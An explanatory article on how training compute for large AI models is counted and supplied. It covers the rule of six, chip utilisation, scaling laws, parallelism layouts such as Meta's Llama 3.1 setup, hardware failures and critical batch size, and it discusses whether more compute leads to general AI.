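# Computing power and cloud access as limits on training large AI models, and the argument that more compute will bring general AI

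## What training compute is and how it is counted

Compute, short for computing power, is the capacity for arithmetic that organisations use to build and run artificial intelligence. Training a large AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months, in data centres that few organisations own or can afford to rent. The amount of compute a developer can assemble therefore limits the models it can train. Some researchers also argue that compute, if it keeps growing, will eventually bring general AI (often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI), which could do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Both the limit and the argument concern training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model.

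### Parameters, training and inference

Nearly all current AI uses neural networks, programs that carry out long chains of multiplications and additions. A network's adjustable numbers are called parameters, and a large language model has billions or trillions of them. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers. Successive layers combine these numbers with the parameters, and the network outputs a probability for every possible next token.

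Training sets the model's parameters, which start out as random numbers. In the forward pass, the network predicts the next token in a passage. The training program then computes the loss, a measure of how far the prediction was from the actual text. In the backward pass, the program works back from the loss to find whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced it. It then shifts every parameter a little in the better direction. Developers repeat this cycle over trillions of tokens in a phase called pre-training, then usually refine the model in further, more specialised phases. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference, and it needs only forward passes.

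Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine does per second. Many writers use "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for either, so readers need to check which one a figure refers to. Nvidia's H100, which became a standard chip for training, is an accelerator, a chip built for many simultaneous calculations. Its peak speed with 16-bit numbers is close to 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP/s, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. The speed roughly doubles with less precise 8-bit numbers, but the usual conventions count every operation as one FLOP whatever its precision. Two training runs with the same FLOP total can therefore take quite different amounts of chip time.

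### The rule of six

An outsider who knows a model's size and the length of its training text can estimate its training compute on the back of an envelope. In the forward pass, the network multiplies an incoming number by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum, so each parameter costs 2 FLOP per token. The backward pass has two jobs to do per parameter. It computes how the loss depends on the parameter itself, and also how the loss depends on the incoming number, which the preceding layer needs for its own correction. Each job takes another multiplication and addition, for 4 FLOP in all. Together:

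training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

People often write this as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula remains standard. For example, *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on methods for predicting how models improve with size, derives its factor of 6 the same way. The European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models (2025) give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

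The rule works well for ordinary models. Erben and colleagues checked it against Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. Most of what the rule leaves out is attention, the step that relates each token to others in the same passage. Attention takes more compute as passages get longer, but Meta used very long passages for only about 5% of the training. A model trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more would need a more detailed formula. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a paper on the emissions from training, gives a range of 5 to 8 for the factor in practice and uses 6.

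A mixture-of-experts model has its parameters in separate blocks, called "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. The N in the formula must therefore be the number of active parameters, those used to process a given token. In the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov guesses at a 2026 frontier model with 10 trillion parameters, of which 1.3 trillion are active. Using the total number of parameters would overstate that model's training compute nearly eightfold.

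The 6ND rule undercounts the compute used in reinforcement learning. The model generates attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes forward passes that a count of training tokens leaves out. Suppose a model writes 100 equally long answers and the developer trains on the best 10. Generation takes 2 FLOP per parameter for every token of all 100 answers, and training takes 6 for every token of the 10. For each token of answer length, the total is 200 + 60 = 260 FLOP per parameter, while 6ND applied to the training text alone gives 60. This omission mattered little when reinforcement learning was a small final step, but it matters more now. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that Elon Musk's company xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on this phase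 for its Grok 4 model as for Grok 3.

The choice of what to count has legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller one learns to imitate. A model's training compute can therefore be far below the total its developer used to produce it. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%.

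### Chips, speed, utilisation and time

The same total can also be reached from the hardware side:

run size = number of chips × peak speed of each × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. It never gets near 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, gives 30% to 50% for large training runs on its methods page, *Estimation*.

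Suppose a hypothetical developer has 100,000 H100s. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, the chips together deliver 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days, which is longer than the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as the usual duration for leading models. To finish in half the time, the developer needs twice as many chips, chips twice as fast, or twice the utilisation. Doubling the number of chips halves the time only if utilisation does not drop as the cluster grows.

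Of the four factors, outsiders know utilisation least well. The manufacturer publishes the chips' peak speed, and the number of chips and the training dates may leak, but the company usually keeps its utilisation private. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of mixture-of-experts models, shows how large the resulting error could be. Its training-compute figure for the large model, about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, uses utilisation measured on the smaller one and is 2.2 times as high as it would be if utilisation were assumed to be 30%. Still, Erben and colleagues report that where analysts can apply both methods to the same model, the hardware figure and the 6ND figure typically agree to within a factor of two.

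### Scaling laws

Developers spend compute on this scale because its effect on the loss has been fairly predictable for years. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, for which they trained language models over a wide range of sizes. When they divided compute well between model size and data, the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%. The returns diminish steeply but smoothly, so a developer can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and estimate the loss of a model trained with far more compute.

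OpenAI's advice on how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens did not last. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that they had trained more than 400 models to study the question. They concluded that developers had been making models too big and training them on too little text, and that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used a similar amount of compute but had four times the parameters and only 300 billion training tokens.

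Under the Chinchilla rule, D = 20N, so the 6ND formula gives training compute of 120N². A hundredfold increase in compute therefore calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the text. The hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model of about 2 trillion parameters on about 41 trillion tokens.

Neither result is a close guide to current practice. The 20-to-1 ratio minimises the loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, so a developer who expects many users has good reason to train a smaller model for longer. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which is 60,000 tokens per parameter. The optimum also changes for mixture-of-experts models, and Nesov puts it at 240 tokens per active parameter for a model that uses one parameter in thirty. A commenter on his post objected that the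 Chinchilla curve comes from experiments far smaller than today's largest runs, and that the best ratio rises with scale. The broader finding, that more compute lowers the loss predictably, has held up better than any particular ratio. But the loss measures only errors in predicting text, and no scaling law establishes whether lowering it leads to general AI.

### The record so far

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown roughly 10,000-fold in total. The estimate is based on models that were among the five largest when released, and has a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. The growth came from more chips, faster chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account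 for about a third of the growth since 2018, but runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely.

The first model that Epoch AI estimated above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is Grok 4, from July of the same year, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI did not disclose this figure. Epoch AI estimated it from known details of Grok 3's training and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled it up, arriving at 246 million H100-hours and a cost of $490 million. At peak speed, that chip time would yield about 8.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the published total implies a utilisation of about 56%, which is above the range that Epoch AI calls typical. At 40% utilisation, the total would be about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The discrepancy is tolerable for an estimate of this kind, but it means that even the first digit is unreliable.

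When a developer publishes a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, Epoch AI uses them to calculate the number of operations, since this method requires the fewest assumptions. Otherwise, it estimates compute from the chips used and the training time. For ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI presented in 2020, it multiplied the reported 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's older V100 by that chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 30%, and got 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. For the most secretive developers, it fits curves of benchmark scores against compute for models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute that would correspond to the model's scores. Epoch AI used this method to estimate 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It advises researchers to exclude such estimates when studying whether compute improves performance, because the estimates are based on the assumption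 that it does.

Estimates of training compute have wide error bars. Epoch AI gives its most confident estimates a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way, its middle class a factor of 10, and its speculative class, which includes GPT-4, a factor of 31. A trend spanning a 10,000-fold range of compute can still be clear despite these errors, but they often make it impossible to tell which of two rival models used more.

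No estimate of this quality is public for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its newest posts up to 3 December 2026, has none. The available figures are informed guesses. Nesov puts one pre-training run at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and thinks it was "probably Mythos 5", an Anthropic model, based on the hardware he believes the company had. One year of fivefold growth from Grok 4 would have led to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nesov's guess is too uncertain for the gap to show a slowdown, and the most recent part of the trend line has the least data behind it.

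### What "general AI" means

Unlike training compute, general AI has no agreed unit, and different systems would qualify under the definitions in use. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This test is demanding, since much valuable work is physical or requires someone to act for weeks without supervision. But a system could pass it and still be very bad at tasks the economy does not reward.

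*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines several levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. The "competent" level requires performance at or above that of the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The "expert" level requires the 90th percentile. The paper places ChatGPT at the lowest level, "emerging" AGI, so under this scheme a prediction of when general AI will arrive must specify a level.

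François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. His objection to measuring performance instead is directly relevant to compute. He argued that a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to almost any level of skill at a given task without making it any better at unfamiliar ones. A model that learned to do most office work well from trillions of examples could meet DeepMind's median-adult standard on nearly every task and still score poorly by Chollet's.

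## How a training run is divided among thousands of chips

### What one chip can do

An H100 runs at its peak speed only while the numbers it needs are already at its arithmetic units. With 16-bit numbers, that peak is 989 TFLOP/s, or 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on language models for Turkish law, measures its own training against this figure. The H100's memory holds 80 GB (its capacity), and the chip can move 3.35 TB a second between the memory and the arithmetic units (its bandwidth), according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a page of specifications and benchmarks.

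Dividing the peak speed by the bandwidth gives 989 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 295. The chip must do about 295 operations for every byte it fetches, or its arithmetic units will sit idle waiting for data.

Training usually meets this requirement because the text exists before the run begins, so a chip can process many tokens at once. A 16-bit parameter takes up 2 bytes, and the forward pass performs 2 operations with it per token, or one operation per byte for each token. The arithmetic units stay busy if the chip applies every parameter it fetches to about 295 tokens at once. This is easy in training, where a batch (the data processed between parameter updates) can hold millions of tokens.

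The true requirement is somewhat higher, because the chip must also read the numbers that represent the tokens and write back the results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, count this traffic for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in training. If both matrices are s by s, the chip does 2s³ operations and moves 3s² numbers, or 6s² bytes. That comes to s/3 operations per byte, so s must be at least about 890. Large models use matrices well above this size; the biggest in the layers of Llama 3.1 405B are 16,384 by 53,248.

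Generating text is different, because the model must finish one token before it can start the next. With a single user, the chip fetches every parameter, uses it for one token, and must fetch it again for the next. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI hardware, gives the example of Llama 2 70B, whose parameters take up 140 GB at 16 bits each and need at least two H100s. For each token, the two chips take about 21 milliseconds to read all the parameters and about 0.07 to do the arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

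An operator can improve on this by serving many users at once, since the chip can then fetch the parameters once to produce a token for each of them. But each conversation also needs its own cache, which stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that the chip doesn't have to recompute them. Users cannot share these caches unless their texts begin the same way. The dimensions that Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B imply a cache of about 0.5 MB per token at 16 bits. A conversation of 131,072 tokens, the longest the model supports, therefore needs 68 GB, which is most of an H100's memory. This is after Meta reduced the cache to a sixteenth of its normal size by having groups of 16 attention heads (parallel parts of the attention step) share their entries. With long texts, memory capacity limits how many users a chip can serve at once, and therefore how busy the chip can be.

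Reinforcement learning has the same problem because the model writes its own training text. In the earlier example, a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10. Generation accounts for 200 of the 260 operations, or 77%. If the chips run at 10% utilisation while generating and 40% while training (both figures are assumptions), generation takes 93% of the chip time. A count of FLOP therefore understates how much hardware reinforcement learning occupies.

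Developers can recover some of the loss. For one stage of Llama 3's fine-tuning, Meta had the model write 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and kept the best. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta more than doubled the speed of generation by allocating cache memory in small pages as needed and storing each prompt's part of the cache once for all its answers.

### Measuring chips for generation

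Chips' arithmetic speed has grown faster than their memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study, found that speed doubled about every 2.3 years and bandwidth only every 4.1 years. At those rates, the number of operations a chip must do per byte to stay busy nearly quadruples in a decade.

Lower precision partly offsets the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Nvidia's newer B200 does 9,000 TFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and has 8 TB/s of bandwidth, so it must do 1,125 operations per byte it reads to run at full speed. Each byte holds two parameters, so the chip does 4 operations per byte for each token. It therefore has to apply every parameter to about 280 tokens at once, only slightly fewer than the H100's 295.

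Peak speed is a poor guide to how much text a chip can generate. Writing for Epoch AI in November, Li (2026) proposed a replacement in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The Inference Performance Index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as agents on long, multi-step tasks. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The result therefore depends on memory capacity, bandwidth, links between chips and support for low precision, as well as on arithmetic. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s, a much larger advantage than it has in peak 8-bit speed.

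Estimates of the world's stock of AI chips depend on the measure used. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold by the index (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) but 2.6-fold by peak 8-bit speed. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300, made up 73% of the total by the index and 50% by peak speed.

These figures are modelled, and the index leaves out the maturity of each chip's software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, an open-weight model, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. The eightfold jump will not soon recur, since Epoch AI's modelling puts Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, at a 2.2-fold gain over the GB300.

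### Why one chip is not enough

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. The usual method needs 16 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient (the number that shows which way to change it, and how strongly), and 12 for the state of the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into updates. Adam, the most common optimiser, stores a more precise copy of each parameter and two running averages of its past gradients, at 4 bytes each.

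A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 16 TB of memory, or 200 chips with 80 GB each, before the chips store any intermediate results. Those results also take up a lot of memory, because the chips must keep numbers from the forward pass to use in the backward pass.

Two hundred H100s would hold a trillion-parameter model, but they would take about 48 years to train it. This assumes 40% utilisation and the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP that the Chinchilla rule gives for a model of that size. To finish in a few months, a developer has to add thousands of chips and keep all of them working on the same model.

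### Four ways to divide the work

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph distinguish four forms of parallelism, which divide training by batch, layer width, model depth and expert. They argue that the list is complete for the matrix multiplications that dominate training. Developers can split a single multiplication among chips, by data or by parameters, or assign different multiplications to different chips, by layer or by expert.

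Data parallelism divides the batch among several groups of chips, each of which holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes different passages. The replicas' gradients differ, so before each update the chips must add them up and give every replica the total, an exchange called an all-reduce. For every number in the result, each chip receives 2(N − 1)/N numbers, where N is the number of chips taking part. This stays close to 2 as N grows, so adding replicas hardly increases the traffic per chip. The exchange happens only once per update, and chips can start it while they are still computing other gradients, so ordinary network cables between racks can carry the traffic.

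Simple data parallelism wastes memory because every replica stores an identical optimiser state. Sharding removes the duplicates by having each chip store the state for only its own slice of the parameters. The chip receives the summed gradients for that slice, updates it, and sends the new values to the other chips. This adds no traffic because an all-reduce normally involves two exchanges anyway, one to sum the gradients and one to distribute the sums.

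Tensor parallelism divides each layer's matrices among a group of chips. Every chip in the group works on the same tokens but computes only part of each multiplication, and the group must combine the partial results before it can start on the next layer. In every layer, during both the forward and the backward pass, the chips exchange the numbers that represent the tokens. They have to wait for this exchange, so any delay lengthens the run. Developers therefore usually confine tensor parallelism to chips joined by very fast links. In Meta's H100 clusters, these are the eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of accelerator Nvidia makes) in one server, connected by Nvidia's NVLink. In the newer NVL72 systems, NVLink connects 72 GPUs.

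Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth. One group of chips holds the first few layers, another holds the next few, and so on. Each group passes its results only to its neighbour, so a normal cluster network is fast enough.

The drawback of a pipeline is idle time. The last stage is idle until the first passage reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work before the last has finished. Developers reduce this idle time by splitting the batch into many micro-batches that go through the pipeline one after another. They also give each stage several thin slices of the model instead of one block, so that the first results arrive sooner. Meta gives the ratio of idle time to working time as (P − 1)/(V × M), where P is the number of stages, V the number of slices per stage and M the number of micro-batches.

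Expert parallelism splits a mixture-of-experts model by placing different experts on different chips. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a component called the router picks experts for every token. Chips send the token's numbers to the chips that hold those experts and get the results back, in both the forward and backward passes. Any chip may need to reach any other in its group, so the traffic is heavy and irregular, and expert parallelism works best over fast links.

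If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the chips holding the other experts must wait. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that every expert receives an equal share, which they call optimistic. Even then, if each token uses one expert in thirty, each expert receives only a thirtieth of the tokens. An H100 therefore needs nearly 9,000 tokens at a time, instead of 295, for each expert to receive enough.

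### A worked layout

Meta used three of these methods for most of the pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B. At full size, the run occupied 16,384 H100s, arranged as follows:

8 (tensor) × 16 (pipeline) × 128 (data) = 16,384

One replica uses 8 × 16 = 128 chips in 16 servers, and each server is one stage of the pipeline. Each stage has eight layers, except the first and last, which have seven because they also convert between tokens and numbers. Each chip holds a 128th of the model, or about 3.2 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, that would fill 51 of the chip's 80 GB. Spreading gradients and optimiser state over the 128 replicas can reduce this to about 7 GB and free the rest of the memory for intermediate results. Meta was able to keep all the intermediate results for passages of 8,192 tokens, whereas developers short of memory often discard some and recompute them.

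For each update, every replica processes 16 passages of 8,192 tokens, for a batch of 16.8 million tokens across the cluster. Each update requires 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the rule of six. Meta measured 400 TFLOP/s per chip, so an update takes about 6.2 seconds.

The network between servers carries 400 gigabits, or 50 GB, per second for each chip. Each chip must receive about 19 GB per update to share gradients at 4 bytes each and new parameters at 2 bytes each. That takes 0.4 seconds, and much of the transfer can happen while the chip is calculating. Pipeline traffic is roughly 9 GB per chip if the eight chips in a server share it evenly.

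Tensor parallelism requires chips to exchange much more data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula gives about 118 GB per chip for each update, though their simplified model combines some exchanges that real models carry out separately. Sending this data over the network between servers would add at least 2.4 seconds to a 6.2-second update. NVLink is about nine times as fast, so the transfer would take about a quarter of a second.

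The cluster's wider network followed the same logic. Meta connected 3,072 GPUs into a pod, within which any half of the chips could communicate with the other half at full speed. The cluster had eight pods, but the links between them had only a seventh of the capacity needed for all chips to use them at full speed. A pod had room for 24 whole replicas, so only the gradient exchange would have to cross between pods, and cheaper, slower links were good enough for that.

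Near the end of pre-training, Meta trained the model on passages of 131,072 tokens, and a single passage produced too many intermediate results for the old layout. Meta reduced the number of replicas from 128 to 8 and divided each passage among 16 groups of chips, a method called context parallelism. Later tokens take more work than earlier ones because the model relates each token to all those before it. To balance the work, Meta cut each passage into 32 pieces and gave each group two, pairing the first piece with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on.

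### Linked and scattered chips

Ten thousand scattered chips cannot do the work of 10,000 closely linked ones, because data would reach them too slowly. Suppose Meta had spread its 16,384 H100s around the world, each with a fast home internet connection of 1 gigabit per second. Each chip would still have to receive about 146 GB per update, which would take nearly 20 minutes. The run needed roughly 900,000 updates, which take about two months in the cluster but would take more than 30 years over the internet, even if messages arrived without delay. The chips' utilisation would drop to about 0.2%.

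Scattered chips remain useful for work that splits into independent jobs, such as serving users, testing small models or generating attempts for reinforcement learning. They can also train one model together if the developer uses a method that exchanges data much less often. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralised training, describes one such project, the community-driven INTELLECT-1. Machines could drop out during training, so the project's software tracked which ones were available and let a returning machine copy the current model from the others.

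### Utilisation in practice

Published measurements of utilisation come from several generations of hardware. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) includes a utilisation calculation for Meta's first LLaMA model, which was trained on Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor. *MegaScale* (2024) describes a training system built by the Chinese company ByteDance for more than 10,000 chips of the A100's generation.

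| Training run | Chips | Utilisation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 2,048 A100s | 49% | *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* |
| ByteDance test runs | up to 12,288 A100-generation chips | 59.1%, falling to 55.2% | *MegaScale* |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 H100s | 43% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | 41% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
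| Llama 3.1 405B, long passages | 16,384 H100s | 38% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Qwen3-4B, further training on Turkish law | H100s | 18.7% (median) | *Mecellem Models* |

A chip can get more done at a lower utilisation. LLaMA 65B processed about 380 tokens per second on each A100, or 148 TFLOP/s by the rule of six. Llama 3.1 405B had a lower utilisation but reached 400 TFLOP/s per chip, because the H100's peak is much higher. A faster chip is harder to keep busy, since the memory and the links have to deliver data faster too. The result for Qwen3-4B is probably due partly to the model's size, because only 4 billion parameters give each chip little arithmetic to do between exchanges.

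Meta's figures show how adding chips lowers utilisation. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, it kept the batch the same size, so each replica had 16 passages per update instead of 32. (Much larger batches would have made each token less useful for training.) With fewer passages in the pipeline, the stages were idle for a larger share of the time. Meta's description implies that each stage held eight slices of one layer each. If every passage was its own micro-batch, the formula gives idle time of 15/(8 × 32), or 6%, before the change and 15/(8 × 16), or 12%, after it. That increase alone would lower utilisation from 43% to just under 41%, so it can explain the whole drop.

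In many systems, chips lose more time to communication than to idle pipelines. ByteDance called communication the major bottleneck in large-scale training. In a test on 256 GPUs, its engineers gained 6.2 percentage points of utilisation by letting chips calculate while data was still on its way. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports a similar bottleneck in training Apertus, a model that used up to 4,096 GPUs of a Swiss supercomputer. The chips were making many small exchanges, each with its own overhead. The engineers merged these exchanges, which cut the waiting time and let more of the communication overlap with calculation.

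Better software can speed up training by amounts comparable to the gains from new hardware. MLPerf Training, a set of standard tests run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how fast competitors' machines complete the same training task. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, an article on the November 2026 round, reports that Nvidia had improved its results by 20% to 85% through software tuning, depending on the model, and AMD by about 20% on the same hardware. The round also included the first test of reinforcement learning on a large language model. This test combines generation and training, so it should show which machines are good at both.

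### Failures

Utilisation describes how well the chips work while the run is in progress, but large runs stop often. In an ordinary synchronous run, every chip must finish its share before any can move to the next update, so one broken chip halts them all. Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B. It had planned 47 of them, for example to update software, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

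Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware failures. It counted 148 faulty GPUs, 72 failures of the GPUs' main memory, 54 software bugs and 35 problems with network switches or cables. GPU faults of all kinds come to 268, or 64% of the total, though Meta's paper gives 58.7%, which does not match its own counts. Six of the GPU faults were cases of silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error.

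Chips that slow down without failing are harder to find, because they slow every other chip and the problem looks like poor communication. Meta built tools that pick out the exchanges between chips most likely to be at fault, and engineers could usually identify the slow chip after checking a few. Training speed also varied by 1% to 2% over the day because GPUs ran slower in the midday heat.

Developers regularly save the state of the model to storage as a checkpoint, so that after a failure the run can restart from the latest checkpoint and repeat only the work done since. The parameters and optimiser state of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 5 TB, which Meta's storage could write in under three seconds at its sustained rate of 2 TB/s. Fast checkpoints and automatic restarts kept the share of time spent on useful training above 90%, and staff had to intervene substantially only three times in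 the 54 days.

### At 100,000 chips

Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. Meta's run, on 16,384 GPUs, had one unexpected interruption for every 2,100 days of GPU time. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one every half hour. Restarting the whole run after each interruption was tolerable at Meta's scale, but it would waste much of the larger cluster's computing time.

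In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), researchers from Meta and other organisations report that a fully synchronous run on about 100,000 GPUs lost 10 minutes to each recovery and spent only 44% of its time on useful training. With their method, when a GPU breaks, only its replica goes offline, and the others continue to exchange gradients without it. The repaired replica then catches up and rejoins with little delay to the rest. This reduced the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80%, and the researchers found no meaningful loss of accuracy in the trained model. If stalls explain all the lost time, these figures imply a failure every 15 to 18 minutes, about twice the rate that Meta's earlier run would suggest.

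Chips also need new software to exchange data at this scale. Llama 3's engineers had already modified Nvidia's standard communication library because it sent many small control messages and made extra copies of the data, and messages in their cluster could take tens of microseconds to arrive. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta developed the modified library, NCCLX, for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, and reports substantial improvements in tests with Llama 4. Recovery from failures remains unsolved. *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems* (2026), a survey, describes software that repairs only the connections a failure has broken. But the training program must restore its own state at the same time, and it is difficult to coordinate the two without restarting every chip.

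Public tests cover much smaller systems than the largest ones in use. The biggest entries in the November 2026 round of MLPerf used 10,240 Nvidia GB300s and 8,192 Google TPU7x chips. According to Hardwareluxx, SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 550,000 GB200s and GB300s, more than fifty times as many chips as the largest entry, so the MLPerf results are weak evidence about a single training run on a machine of that size.

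Lost time can matter as much as low utilisation. The hypothetical developer with 100,000 H100s would need 145 days for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation if the chips never stopped. The run would take 330 days if only 44% of the time were useful, and 181 days if 80% were.

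## Why adding chips eventually stops speeding up a run

A developer who has lost weeks to failures and idle time can try to make up the delay by adding chips. At today's scale, doubling the number of chips nearly halves the length of a run, but there are two reasons why adding chips stops helping at much larger scales.

One limit is data movement. Each chip in a bigger cluster gets a smaller piece of the work, and if the piece is small enough, the chip finishes it before the data for the next piece arrives. Utilisation then falls, but the run still gets faster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would train a model about five times as fast.

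The other limit is latency, the delay before a result arrives, however small the calculation or message. Each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced, and within an update the data must pass through the model's layers in order, so the delays add up. Once they account for the whole length of the run, using ten times as many chips would give each chip a tenth of the work, but the run would take just as long.

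### Critical batch size

A developer can reduce the number of updates by increasing the batch size, the amount of text processed in each update. Doubling it would have halved the roughly 900,000 updates that Llama 3.1 405B needed. But beyond a point called the critical batch size, adding more text to each update brings sharply smaller gains.

Larger batches reduce noise in the gradient, but this helps less as the batch grows. Different passages call for different changes to the parameters, so the average over a batch only estimates the change that would suit all the text. Similarly, an opinion poll of a thousand people is much more reliable than a poll of ten, but going from a million people to two million hardly changes the result. Doubling a small batch makes the estimate much more reliable, so the developer can safely take a larger step, but doubling a very large batch adds little because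 the direction is already clear.

McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI put this into a formula in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). They defined a noise scale, which in its simple form is the variance of the gradient between examples (summed over all parameters) divided by the squared length of the true gradient. In their model:

improvement per update = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

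A batch a tenth the size of the noise scale gives 9% of the largest possible improvement per update, a batch equal to it gives 50%, and one ten times as large gives 91%. The first tenfold increase therefore makes each update 5.5 times as useful, but the second makes it only 1.8 times as useful. If the noise scale stayed constant, a run with a batch equal to it would need twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of text. McCandlish and colleagues took this point as the critical batch size.

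The noise scale rises during training because, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph explain, the better a model's predictions are, the more text it takes to detect their remaining errors. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) concluded that since harder tasks tend to have noisier gradients, larger batches would probably become useful and remove one potential limit on growth.

The formula assumes that developers use plain gradient descent, though most use Adam. Its simple form also makes the strong assumption that the loss curves equally in every direction. Merrill, Arora and colleagues therefore measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025). They took saved checkpoints of two open models, OLMo 1B and 7B, and continued training from each with several batch sizes. After 2 billion tokens, they looked for the largest batch whose loss was within 0.01 of the loss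 with smaller ones.

For both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. Meta used the same batch size for Llama 3.1 405B. The noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for the 7B model it didn't follow the same trend. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) uses the noise scale only as a useful intuition for where the gains from larger batches tail off.

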